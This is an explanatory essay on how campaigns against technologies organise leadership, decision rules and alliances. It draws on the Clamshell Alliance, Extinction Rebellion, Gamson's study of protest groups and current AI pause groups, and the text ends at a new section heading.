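# How campaigns to restrict or halt a technology organise their leadership and alliances

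## The choices a campaign against a technology has to make

A campaign against a technology is an organised effort to make governments or companies pause, restrict or ban its development or use. Such campaigns have targeted nuclear weapons and power stations, engineered bacteria and crops, landmines, fossil fuels and, since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some demand a permanent ban, while others want a moratorium, a halt that lasts for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Campaigners on AI usually call this a pause. A campaign normally includes many movement organisations, which are named groups with members or staff that pursue the movement's goal. These groups have to work out how to make decisions together, whom to accept as allies, who will talk to officials and what that person may concede.

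### What sets these campaigns apart

The subject is technical, so a campaign needs experts, many of whom work for the industry it opposes. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised specialists who share beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy project. Such specialists have access to ministers and executives whom protesters never meet. As employees, they also have some bargaining power. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Expert support does not guarantee success, however. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in 2013 with many AI researchers among its members, and by the time Belfield wrote, it had put autonomous weapons on the international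 agenda but had not won a ban.

The industry is usually concentrated, while public concern is spread thin. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few firms that each stand to lose a lot will organise more readily than millions of people who each stand to lose a little. Da Rui and Fournes give an example from their own campaign in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed to see more public support. This is one anecdote from an essay that asks for donations, but it fits Olson's argument well enough. Concentration can also help a campaign, because there are few companies to target. The group Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others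 credibly do the same, a demand that would make little sense in an industry of thousands of firms. Sloan writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that this demand was the reason for joining the group's July march in San Francisco.

Often the harm lies in the future, and nobody can yet point to a victim. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the institution behind it. The study chose well-documented cases for their variety, so it cannot give a success rate. The outcome depended partly on how tangible the harm was and whether anyone could trace it to a culprit. British students, who could point to their exam grades, forced the withdrawal of the algorithm that had produced them. Where harm was diffuse or hard to attribute, public-interest groups acted on behalf of the people exposed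 to it. An accident can suddenly make a future harm tangible, but campaigns do not always get one. *Go Mobilize*, an essay that compares several technologies, contrasts nuclear power, which had Fukushima, with genetically modified crops, which never had a comparable event. European campaigners still won restrictions on those crops.

Finally, meeting the campaign's demand may require several governments to act. One government can stop a nuclear power station, but software and research can move to another country. Pi and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that did not comply with European privacy fines and had no establishment or assets in the European Union for regulators to reach. A campaign that wants to halt a line of research everywhere has to persuade rival states to halt it together, which is why several AI groups ask for a treaty.

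### Four forms of organisation

The simplest form is a single organisation with one staff and one chain of command, such as ControlAI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, called ControlAI the most professionalised of the AI campaign groups. It buys advertising and lobbies legislators but does not hold demonstrations.

A federation is a set of local or national groups that share a name, rules and a central body but otherwise govern themselves. PauseAI describes itself as a federation. Its chapters accept a charter, and the central body can withdraw their right to use the name.

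In a coalition, separate organisations keep their own identity and act together on a shared demand. On 20 October 2026 the American nonprofit Irreplaceable held a walkout for a freeze on AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partners, including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch and Evitable, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Activists rallied across 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), although only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Other coalitions are permanent, such as the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and its own chief executive. It aims to steer AI, and its main lines of work do not include calling for a halt.

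In a leaderless network, groups act together but nobody has the authority to decide for all of them. Local opposition to data centres in the United States looks rather like this. Transformer reported that activists in different places were increasingly coordinating, but a town that stops its own data centre does not commit other towns to anything.

Campaign groups that share a name may be organised separately. PauseAI's *About Us* listed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, among the leaders of its national chapters in early 2026, but Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. An official who reached an understanding with one group would have no commitment from the other.

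### Coalitions of organisations and "advocacy coalitions"

Political scientists use a similar term, "advocacy coalition", for a different kind of group: people inside and outside government who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate their actions over time. Paul Sabatier used the term this way in his advocacy coalition framework, which he published in 1988 and later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. Legislators, civil servants, scientists, journalists and lobbyists can all belong to an advocacy coalition without formally joining it. A researcher identifies the coalition from what people believe and do, and normally finds at least one rival coalition working on the same policy.

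Sabatier sorted beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as those about liberty or people's place in nature. Policy core beliefs are about how serious a particular problem is, what causes it, and whether the state or the market should deal with it. Secondary beliefs cover details such as the level of a threshold or the size of a budget. People change their secondary beliefs fairly easily but rarely change their policy core beliefs. Sabatier therefore expected a major policy change to take a decade or more and usually to require an outside event, such as an economic crisis or a new government.

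A sympathetic legislator who coordinates with campaigners is part of their advocacy coalition even if she never signs a statement, while organisations that sign the same statement may hold different policy core beliefs. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a joint march in London where PauseAI's leaders spoke of a threat to human existence and other speakers talked about different effects of AI. Such partners can march together, but on Sabatier's account they are likely to split when an official offers to deal with one harm and not the other.

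A campaign has to decide how much agreement it needs among its members. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, argued in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement's mix of tactics works because its members share an overall goal. AI campaigners cannot assume they share one, since some want a treaty against superintelligence and others want fewer data centres.

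### The four decisions

1. **How to decide.** Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participant blocks it. Under accountable leadership, named people with defined powers decide, and they report to a known body that can remove them. There are many arrangements in between.
2. **With whom to ally.** Allies bring numbers, money or access, and they expect a say in the common demand, the one request that all members of a coalition agree to make in public. A large coalition usually also needs a steering committee, a small set of member organisations that decides its policy between general meetings.
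3. **Who speaks.** The campaign can send an organiser, a scientist or a professional lobbyist. Whoever goes needs a mandate, which sets out what the campaign has authorised that person to say, offer and accept.
4. **What may be conceded.** Officials rarely offer everything. The campaign has to settle which smaller offers it would take, preferably before one arrives.

Campaigns do not always make these choices in this order. PauseAI began with one man and a protest, and set its rules later. But each choice limits the options for the next, as a hypothetical example shows.

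The way a campaign makes decisions can determine who its allies are. Suppose 20 local groups want a national ban on planting an engineered grass. At their first meeting they adopt a consensus rule, because no group wants the other 19 to outvote it. Some months later a farmers' union offers to join if the groups will ask for a five-year moratorium instead of a ban. Eighteen groups agree, but the consensus rule lets the other two block the change, and the union leaves.

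Requiring consensus made this outcome more likely. If each group has a 95% chance of accepting a reasonable proposal, and each decides independently, the chance that all 20 accept is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 90% chance for each group, it falls to 12%. If the approval of 14 groups were enough, the chance of passing would exceed 99% in both cases. Real groups talk to one another and amend proposals until most people can accept them, so the calculation overstates the difficulty of consensus, but each additional group with a veto still makes approval less likely.

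Next the agriculture minister offers to ban the grass near rivers for three years, and wants an answer by Friday. The botanist negotiating for the groups may agree only to what all 20 have approved, which is a complete ban, and so can neither accept the offer nor propose a five-year ban on all farmland instead. The groups cannot meet until the following week, and by then the minister has turned to other matters. Changing the rule that all 20 must agree would also require all 20 to agree, so the two groups that most value their veto can block the change.

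If the 20 groups had elected a committee of five at the start, they would probably have won the farmers' support and given the minister an answer by Friday. But the two groups that wanted a complete ban never agreed to anything less, and they might well have kept picketing seed merchants. The minister could then have asked what the government had gained from its concession. A consensus rule slows agreement, but it commits everyone who took part to the result.

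### The campaigns, in order of starting date

| Campaign | Dates | What campaigners wanted |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear disarmament | From 1958 | Britain to give up its nuclear weapons |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1974–76 | A halt to the riskiest gene-splicing experiments until safety rules existed |
| Seabrook, New Hampshire | From 1976; mass occupation in 1977 | No nuclear power station at Seabrook |
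| US Nuclear Freeze | 1980 to the mid-1980s | A joint US–Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons |
| Landmines treaty | 1992–97 | An international ban on anti-personnel mines |
| Genetically modified crops, chiefly in Europe | From the mid-1990s | A ban or moratorium on growing and selling them |
| Nuclear-ban treaty | 2007–17 | A treaty that outlaws nuclear weapons |
| US climate legislation | 2007–10 | A national cap on greenhouse-gas emissions, with tradable permits |
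| Extinction Rebellion, Britain | From 2018 | Rapid cuts in emissions, and a citizens' assembly to direct them |
| AI | From 2023 | A pause, a ban or binding limits on the most advanced systems |

All of these campaigns became well known. Campaigns that fell apart in their first year left few records, so the list favours groups that were at least passably organised.

### Who campaigns on AI at the end of 2026

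Campaigns against AI differ in what they demand. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023 and Maxime Fournes now leads as chief executive, wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. PauseAI US also wants a treaty, and the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore* gives the group's aim as a pause until there is representative oversight and development can continue safely. Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, and it practises civil disobedience. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), its two founders had earlier taken part in PauseAI, Stop AI removed both in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five coleaders. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark and which is PauseAI's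 largest single funder, also backs such a prohibition in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 and Jon Warnow has directed since August, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement. Irreplaceable, which climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and labour unions launched in August, wants a freeze and federal legislation. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls for citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government, which leaves open whether the assemblies would halt anything.

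These demands overlap enough that PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but a pause that ends when conditions are met would not satisfy Stop AI. The British groups, at least, are growing. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that two people attended the group's first protest in 2023. Its London march in November 2026 drew hundreds, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, or around 1,000, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their own London march, which also drew hundreds.

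## Deciding without leaders

Campaigners who want nobody in charge still have to agree on where to march and how to answer an official's offer. The best-known method comes from the American anti-nuclear movement. In 1976, opponents of a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, formed the Clamshell Alliance and borrowed their decision rule from the Quakers. According to the Alliance's own history, *Taking Direct Action*, similar groups elsewhere then adopted the model.

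### From affinity group to council

The smallest unit is the affinity group, a handful of people who trust each other and act together within a larger protest. Clamshell members formed theirs through a compulsory five- to seven-hour training session in nonviolence. The Harvard Crimson reported that each group at the 1977 occupation of the Seabrook site carried food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days and had a supporter off site who could arrange more food or legal help.

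Downey (1986), in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, drew on two years of fieldwork to describe how the Alliance made decisions. By 1978 a proposal went through roughly these steps:

1. A local group discusses the proposal. A facilitator runs the meeting but has no power to rule on anything, and a "vibes-watcher" keeps an eye on the mood and on whether men are doing all the talking.
2. The group looks for a version that everyone can accept. Members with doubts can record a reservation, stand aside or leave the group, and the proposal still passes. If a member blocks, it fails.
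3. The group sends a delegate, called a "spoke", to a council. The spoke carries the group's view and has no authority to agree to anything else.
4. If the groups agree, the council records a decision. If they disagree, or the council changes the proposal, the spokes take it home and the process starts again.

In the Clamshell Alliance, spokespeople from 13 regions met monthly as the Coordinating Committee, and larger matters went to a congress of members held every few months. A new proposal took at least two months to become an Alliance-wide decision.

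Suppose a campaign that works this way has 200 members in 20 affinity groups of ten, and has agreed to blockade a building site in June. In May the company offers to suspend work for six months if the campaign calls off the blockade. Every member wants to accept except one, who blocks the proposal because she thinks any deal with the company is wrong. Her group has no consensus, so its spoke cannot agree at the council, and the council cannot accept the offer. The blockade goes ahead because it is the last plan everyone agreed to. Under a consensus rule, a member who prefers the existing plan can keep it by blocking every alternative.

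A large group can struggle to reach a decision even if each member rarely blocks one. The calculation for the 20 groups opposing the engineered grass also applies to individuals. If each member has a 1% chance of blocking, a group of 200 has only a 13% chance of reaching a decision. The chance is 83% for the 18 people whom police arrested at the Clamshell's first occupation, and less than one in a million for the 1,414 at the third. The Alliance accepted a block only for "serious, principled objections", but Downey reports that a single disruptive person immobilised it on several occasions. Members could not always tell whether such a person was sincere or a police agent.

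### Why campaigners choose it

People keep to decisions that they helped to make, even ones that a leader could hardly order volunteers to follow. After the 1977 arrests, the Clamshell's members refused bail and went on holding meetings in the armories where the state held them. About half of them left early, but more than 500 were still there 13 days later, when the state released everyone without bail.

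Local groups can also act quickly, because they need nobody's permission. Extinction Rebellion (XR), the British climate movement, began in May 2018, and by December 2020 its website listed 1,138 groups in 70 countries (Fotaki and Foroughi, 2021, *Extinction Rebellion*). Sam Knights, who helped set it up in London, told Shadijanova that the flexible structure had been "incredibly helpful" in the early days (Shadijanova, 2023, *Is Extinction Rebellion's Structure Fit for Purpose?*).

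A campaign without leaders is harder for the authorities to stop through arrests or win over through flattery. When New Hampshire tried to prosecute five Clamshell members as leaders, scores of people wore "Clam Leader" buttons to a rally. Having no leaders is less of a protection against spying than against these tactics. The Clamshell held open meetings on principle, and in 1978 its members learned that state police were photographing attendees and that the power company was tapping activists' home phones.

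Many members care more about the principle than about any of these advantages. The Clamshell objected to nuclear power partly because it gave a few companies and officials control over everyone else, so members thought a campaign run from the top would repeat the wrong it was fighting. One former member told Downey that the success of the process "was sort of a goal" in itself.

### The Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook

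The Alliance took its plan from Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 protesters had forced their way onto the site of a nuclear power station in 1975 and held it for more than a year, until the authorities gave up the project. At Seabrook, the organisers wanted each occupation to be ten times the size of the one before. Police arrested 18 people there on 1 August 1976 and 180 three weeks later.

On 30 April 1977 about 1,800 people walked onto the site, pitched tents and held meetings. Police did not stop them and began making arrests the next day. Downey counts 1,414 arrests and the Alliance 1,415. The detention that followed made national news, and within a year activists around the country had founded about three dozen similar groups.

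The Alliance planned its next occupation for 24 June 1978 with 18,000 people, and by May more than 5,000 had completed the training. By then the builders had put tall fences around the site. Some members wanted to cut the fences because they saw no other way to occupy the site. Others considered this violent, or thought it would provoke the police and lose local support. The Alliance argued for months without reaching consensus.

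New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, knew about the argument. A few weeks before the occupation, he offered the Alliance the site for a legal rally if it would call the occupation off, and he told the press before he told the Alliance. The Alliance later learned that he had timed the offer to exploit its divisions and its slow decision-making.

At first the Coordinating Committee followed the rules and consulted the local groups. It found strong support for going ahead and replied to the offer with conditions that included an immediate end to construction. The state and the press took this as a refusal. Newspapers then ran more stories predicting a violent invasion, and all but one of the landowners who had offered the occupiers a place to gather withdrew. The committee held an emergency meeting and, after many hours, dropped its conditions and accepted the offer.

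One of the committee's members, who lived near the site, defends that decision in *The Grapes of Rath*, a memoir on the Alliance's website. There was a deadline, and the local residents the campaign depended on no longer wanted an occupation. In its founding statement, the Alliance had promised communities the right to decide their own future. The spokes reached consensus among themselves, but they had no authority to agree to something their groups had not approved. The Crimson reported that representatives of the affinity groups at the 1977 occupation had elected small bodies to make decisions on the spot. Nobody had given the committee a similar power to answer an offer from the state.

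The rally drew 18,000 people according to the memoir, and more than 20,000 according to Downey. It was peaceful, and construction continued. Members accused the committee of elitism and of subverting the process. In January 1979 a congress considered 55 proposals and passed none. At another congress that March, which Downey attended, about 150 members spent a weekend discussing whether to allow a vote when consensus failed. Many had come wanting an 80% threshold, but they settled on 90%. Members stood and cheered the decision, which came after the facilitator had persuaded five objectors, one at a time, to have their concerns noted instead of blocking it.

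The new rule did not settle the dispute about fences, because neither side could get 90%. In June the Alliance agreed to endorse a fence-cutting occupation only if a separate organisation ran it. The members who wanted one formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75% majority. The Alliance's own rally in June 1979 attracted only a few hundred people and left it in debt. The Coalition's first attempt at an occupation, in October 1979, met water cannon, tear gas and clubs. Downey writes that police kept 3,000 people off the site, but according to the Alliance's history, about 2,000 people pulled down fences and got in before police dispersed them. In January 1980 the two sides tried to reconcile and agreed to support any protest that did not involve "violence against people", The Harvard Crimson reported. The Coalition's second attempt, in May 1980, drew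 1,800 people and 900 police officers, and also failed. According to Downey, both groups had disbanded by the end of 1981, although the Alliance's history describes smaller Clamshell protests well into the 1980s.

According to the memoir, accepting the offer probably hastened the Alliance's decline, but its divisions would have finished it anyway. The experience of the breakaway group supports this. It could decide by majority but did no better, because by then the police had learned to keep protesters off the site. The consensus rule had done its damage earlier, by stopping the Alliance from settling the question of the fences while there was still time. When the offer came, the committee therefore had to choose between an occupation that the neighbours opposed and a deal that it had no right to make.

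One reactor at Seabrook began commercial operation in August 1990, 11 years late, and the owners cancelled the other. The power company had gone bankrupt in 1987. The Alliance gives part of the credit to a campaign against charging customers for the plant before it produced any electricity. These charges became the main issue in the 1978 election for governor. The campaign worked through elections and the legislature and did not need consensus among thousands of occupiers.

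### Freeman and Levine on hidden leaders

The members who called the Coordinating Committee elitist knew who was on it, but Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, had already described groups whose members could not tell who was making the decisions. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), she argued that any group that lasts will develop a structure, whether or not it admits to having one. In the women's liberation groups she knew, the structure was usually a set of friends who talked between meetings, heard news first and took one another's opinions more seriously than other people's. They were not necessarily plotting anything, but nobody had appointed them, so nobody could dismiss them, and newcomers could not find out how to influence a decision. The press needed someone to quote and chose its own "stars", whom the other women resented for speaking on their behalf.

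Freeman proposed that groups assign specific tasks to specific people democratically and hold them accountable to the group, rather than rely on friendship or a chain of command. She wanted groups to spread authority among many members and rotate it, though slowly enough for each person to learn the job. She also wanted them to match tasks to people's abilities, share information widely and give everyone equal access to skills and equipment.

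Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the journal Black Rose, that Freeman had mistaken small groups, the movement's main strength, for a stage it had to outgrow. She argued that when members of a small group trust each other, they notice when someone dominates and can deal with it face to face, which rules cannot do for them. In her view, the left's large formal organisations had plenty of meetings and officers, but they wore people out and reproduced the habits of the men who ran them.

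Levine's case is strongest for a group of ten, but Levine does not explain how 20 such groups should choose between two plans, or who should reply to an attorney general. Freeman's remedies address that problem, but they depend on members agreeing to hand over some authority, and many of the Clamshell's members would not.

### Tactical freeze

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described another weakness, which she called a "tactical freeze". A movement that has gathered an enormous crowd in a few days may be unable to change its tactics or negotiate, so it repeats whatever drew the crowd. Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, money and speakers, and in doing so learned how to settle arguments and whom to rely on. Social media lets organisers skip most of that work, so they may already have a crowd when they face their first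 hard decision, but no way to make it. When the government offered to talk to the protesters occupying Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013, the protesters had no agreed way to choose representatives or decide on a reply. Tufekci added that officials are less impressed by crowds now that they have noticed how easy it has become to assemble one.

Her explanation does not cover the Clamshell, which had no internet and trained people for months. It still kept planning a larger version of the same occupation after fences had made the original impossible. In a memoir, the committee member blames a "fixation on occupations". Slow preparation evidently does not prevent a freeze if a few members can block every new tactic.

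XR, which organises largely online, did change its tactics. The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says 'we quit'* discusses XR's break with disruptive protest, and in April 2023 the group held a mass gathering in London called The Big One. By then many of those who preferred blocking roads had left with XR's co-founder Roger Hallam for groups such as Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil, which probably made the change easier to agree on.

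### Extinction Rebellion and Canning Town

The founders of Extinction Rebellion (XR) knew the objections to consensus, and in early 2019 the movement adopted what it calls a self-organising system (SOS). XR's *General SOS guidance* explains that this was partly to avoid the problems that had undermined Occupy. The basic unit is the circle, a team with a written mandate that covers its purpose, its continuing tasks and sometimes a "domain", a resource such as a bank account that others may use only with the team's permission. Broader circles create smaller ones and delegate work to them. Every circle elects an Internal Coordinator, who sets its priorities, and an External Coordinator, who represents it in the broader circle.

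Individuals make most decisions without a meeting, because their roles come with their own mandates. If a decision is contentious and there is time, they must consult the people it affects, but they need not follow the advice. Only changes to mandates and policies go to the whole circle, where an objection counts if it shows that the proposal would cause harm, but not if a member merely thinks it will not work.

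The system applies to the national teams of Extinction Rebellion (XR). The tenth of XR's founding principles, set out in its *XR UK Ways of Working and Constitution*, lets any other person or group act in XR's name without asking permission, provided that the action fits the ten principles.

In October 2019, during two weeks of protest in London, a notice on XR's website announced that several affinity groups would disrupt the Underground on the 17th. Members objected at once. Left Foot Forward's *Extinction Rebellion supporters voted ‘overwhelmingly’ against tube shutdown going ahead* (2019) reports that 73% of the 3,754 people who answered a poll on the messaging app Telegram opposed the action in any circumstances. Anyone in the group could presumably vote, so the poll was not a proper sample, but Fotaki and Foroughi cite other polls in which 70% to 80% were opposed. An assembly of about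 1,500 people in Trafalgar Square also rejected the plan, according to Left Foot Forward's sources, and XR's political strategy group unanimously advised against it.

Some of the planners dropped out when they heard this. The rest climbed onto trains at Stratford, Canning Town and Shadwell during the morning rush hour. At Canning Town, in a largely working-class area, angry commuters dragged two of them off the roof of a train, and video of this spread worldwide. The same day XR conceded in *Today's tube action* (2019) that very few people in the movement had wanted this to happen. After two earlier disputes XR had required other teams to scrutinise proposals for national actions, but this did not apply to the people on the trains because they belonged to no national team. Rupert Read, a member of the strategy group, said that XR should have disowned the action the day before but seemed to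 have no process for doing so.

Either a majority vote or a consensus rule would have stopped the London action, but XR used neither for its affinity groups. This let a handful of people act in the name of thousands who had told them not to, whereas at Seabrook a single person could stop thousands from acting. Most commuters had no way of knowing that the people on the roof spoke for a small minority.

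Fotaki and Foroughi followed the argument in the online forum of one local group. Several members asked how supposedly independent activists had been able to advertise on the movement's website, which ordinary members could not use. Others complained that they could not vote out the founders, because the founders held no official position. Freeman had described a very similar problem almost 50 years earlier. Within days the conversation had moved on to solidarity and learning from mistakes, and members went on describing XR as leaderless. Fotaki and Foroughi studied only one forum over a few months and interpreted the material through psychoanalysis, so their study cannot show how common such complaints were.

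XR began reviewing its structure in 2020 and has since replaced the Anchor Circle, its original central team, with the Rebel Hive, to which the nations and regions elect representatives. Extinction Rebellion's *XR UK Constitution* (2026), the latest version of its rules, limits coordinators to six months before they must stand again and allows any member of a circle to call an election for any role at any time. A broader circle can take back a domain it has delegated or dissolve a circle. A circle may take a simple majority vote if it cannot agree after two meetings or if a decision cannot wait.

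These provisions meet most of Freeman's demands and would let the Hive control who posts on the national website, but they bind only the Hive and the circles within it. A group outside can adopt the constitution or ignore it, and the tenth principle remains in force. If another affinity group decided to climb onto a train, XR could refuse to advertise the action, but its rules would not require the group to ask anyone first.

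### Signs of failure and conditions for success

Poor attendance is an early sign that a group is struggling to decide without leaders. The Clamshell Alliance's local meetings lasted three to four hours, and members joked about "consensus by attrition", in which whoever stayed longest got their way. Many people came to congresses only for the final session. In early 1981 the Alliance chose a place for its next congress although nobody from that region was at the meeting, and the congress never took place.

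A campaign is in trouble when its meetings are more concerned with its own procedures than with the technology it opposes. By March 1979 every discussion group at the Clamshell's congress had put structure and process at the top of its list of problems, ahead of the power station. A campaign is also in trouble when its delegates make "emergency" decisions that the rules do not allow, or when members cannot say who approved something. A former XR activist told Shadijanova that he often had no idea who was in control or whom to speak to. Such confusion is a warning even if nobody has yet done anything embarrassing, because reporters and officials will have the same difficulty.

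Freeman herself listed conditions under which an unstructured group can work. It needs a narrow, specific task and a small membership with a similar outlook. Its members must communicate constantly and be able to do one another's jobs. The Clamshell's first occupation met these conditions almost perfectly, with 18 trained people, all from New Hampshire, who planned to walk down a railway line and sit on a building site. The third occupation was far larger, but its members still agreed on the tactic, and the police gave them time to hold their meetings. By 1978, members no longer agreed on tactics, and the state had set a deadline.

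Larger groups can do without permanent leaders if they are strict about doing the work that leaders would otherwise do. *The struggle for good leadership in social movement organizations*, a study of groups that distrust formal leadership, found that activists avoided permanent positions but had precise ideas about good leadership and worked hard to achieve it. In a campaign against a technology, the work of leadership includes deciding in advance who may respond to an offer and within what limits. The Clamshell trained more than 5,000 people for arrest in 1978 but had not decided who could accept an offer from the attorney general.

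## Building a leadership that can be held to account

In 1978 the Clamshell Alliance needed someone who had the authority to answer New Hampshire's attorney general and whom its members could replace if they disliked the answer. Accountable leadership is meant to combine that authority with control by members, through named posts, written powers, regular reports and a right of removal.

Leaving out any of this causes trouble. Members of Extinction Rebellion (XR) could not vote out founders who held no official position. The Clamshell's Coordinating Committee had known members and limited powers, but when it exceeded them, the local groups could only complain afterwards. A right of removal is also weak if the people who hold it meet only once a year, or hear only what the leaders choose to tell them.

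### Members, chapters, boards and funders

Members do most of the work in a volunteer campaign, so they have a strong claim to choose its leaders, but somebody has to decide who counts as a member. In September 2025, PauseAI announced in its newsletter that it had over 600 members. In an earlier roadmap, it had claimed more than 2,000, counting people on its Discord chat server. The two groups might well elect different leaders, and opponents could easily join a chat server to influence the vote.

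Chapter leaders are easier to identify and usually know more about the campaign. But if each chapter has one vote, five people in one country can cancel out 200 in another. A board of three or five can meet within a day and is often legally responsible for the money, but its members may owe their seats to the founder or to each other. A funder can influence the leadership without holding a seat, because it can decline to renew a grant.

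A campaign's board, chapters, members and funders can want different things. Suppose the campaign against the engineered grass now has a chief executive, a board of five, 20 chapters and a foundation that pays 60% of its costs. The agriculture minister offers to license the grass field by field instead of halting it. Chapters next to the trial fields oppose the offer, while most members, who live in cities, would take it. The board is worried because the campaign has money for only four more months. The foundation has spent years promoting licences, and its grant comes up for renewal in June. If only the board can dismiss the chief executive and only the foundation can keep her staff paid, she has more reason to listen to them than to the chapters or the members, even if nobody tells her to.

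### Gamson's 53 groups

The American sociologist William Gamson tried to find out what kind of organisation helps a campaign win. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he took a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He recorded how each group was organised, what tactics it used and what became of it.

Gamson measured a group's success by whether its opponent came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests (acceptance) and whether the people it campaigned for gained what it had sought, during the campaign or in its aftermath (new advantages). *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) lists the four possible results as full response (both), pre-emption (new advantages only), co-optation (acceptance only) and collapse (neither). For a campaign against a technology, pre-emption could be a ban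 from a government that refuses to meet the campaigners. Co-optation, in Gamson's narrow sense, could be a seat on an advisory panel that leads to no restrictions.

According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, 58% of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. Fuller reports that 49% won most or all of the advantages they sought. In a sample of 53, these figures come to 31 and 26 groups, so about five groups won acceptance and little else, and 22 won neither acceptance nor new advantages.

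Gamson counted a group as centralised if it had one dominant leader or another form of central leadership, such as a committee. A bureaucratic group had a written constitution or charter, a list of formal members and at least three levels of internal division. Centralised groups and bureaucratic groups both succeeded more often than the rest. The 43% of groups that formally split succeeded less often. Kretschmer adds that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were the best at avoiding splits, and that studies of anti-war and anti-nuclear groups also link decentralised authority with splitting. The Clamshell, which broke up in a dispute over fences, fits this pattern.

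This is weaker evidence for accountable leadership than it may appear. Gamson counted a group as "centralised" whether it was run by an elected committee or by an autocrat whom nobody could remove, so he was testing whether concentrated authority and paperwork help, not whether giving members the power to dismiss their leaders helps. The sample is also small. With 23 groups that split and 30 that did not, a difference between two success rates near 50% would have to be about 27 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison also does not show whether a group's organisation affected its success or the reverse. A group may split because it is losing, and a union that employers have accepted can afford an office and a membership list.

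### Goldstone's reanalysis and Gamson's reply

Gamson published his complete data, so other sociologists could check his conclusions. The most damaging check was Jack Goldstone's *The Weakness of Organization* (1980). If organisation helped, the better-organised groups should have won sooner. Goldstone modelled the timing of success as a random process and found that it did not depend on groups' organisation or tactics. He argued that groups won when a broad national crisis gave them an opening. He also objected to some of Gamson's choices about which groups to include and how to record their results.

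Gamson defended his study the same year in *Understanding the Careers of Challenging Groups*. Other sociologists joined the exchange, which Giugni describes as mostly about method. Neither man could settle it with 53 cases, many of them trade unions whose successes and failures were connected. If one union's victory made the next one easier, the sample contained less independent evidence than its size suggests.

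Later researchers applied better statistics to the same groups. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy their opponents usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups that fought alone. According to Giugni's summary of their results, the absence of factional splits was the next most important factor, followed by specific, limited goals. In 1981 John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross found that centralisation and bureaucracy helped groups to win acceptance but not new advantages. The textbook chapter suggests that such groups win acceptance because an opponent can tell who leads them and so can talk to them. In 1992 Scott Frey and colleagues ran the analysis on three versions of the sample, including one with Goldstone's corrections. Splits and the aim of displacing an opponent still appeared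 to reduce a group's chances of winning new advantages.

The finding about splits has therefore held up better than the finding about central leadership, but the two may be connected. If central leadership helps mainly by preventing splits, an analysis that compares groups with equal records on splits will make leadership look useless. Goldstone's point about crises is also compatible with leadership mattering, because a campaign that cannot agree on how to respond to a crisis gains little from it. A campaign does not have to suppress disagreement to stay together. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) points out that infighting does not inevitably end in a split. The Clamshell lacked a way to end an argument while both sides were still members.

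The evidence on accountability itself is much narrower. Marshall Ganz compared the United Farm Workers, the California union that Cesar Chavez led, with a better-funded rival that failed to organise the same workers between 1959 and 1966. He concluded that leaders make better strategic decisions when they must answer to the people they represent at regular, open meetings whose decisions lead to action. He also found that it helped if a union got at least some of its money from its own members. This is only one comparison, and Ganz was on the winning union's leadership team. These strengths can also be lost, as Chavez forced out many of his senior colleagues in the late 1970s and Ganz left in 1981.

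### Michels, and Piven and Cloward

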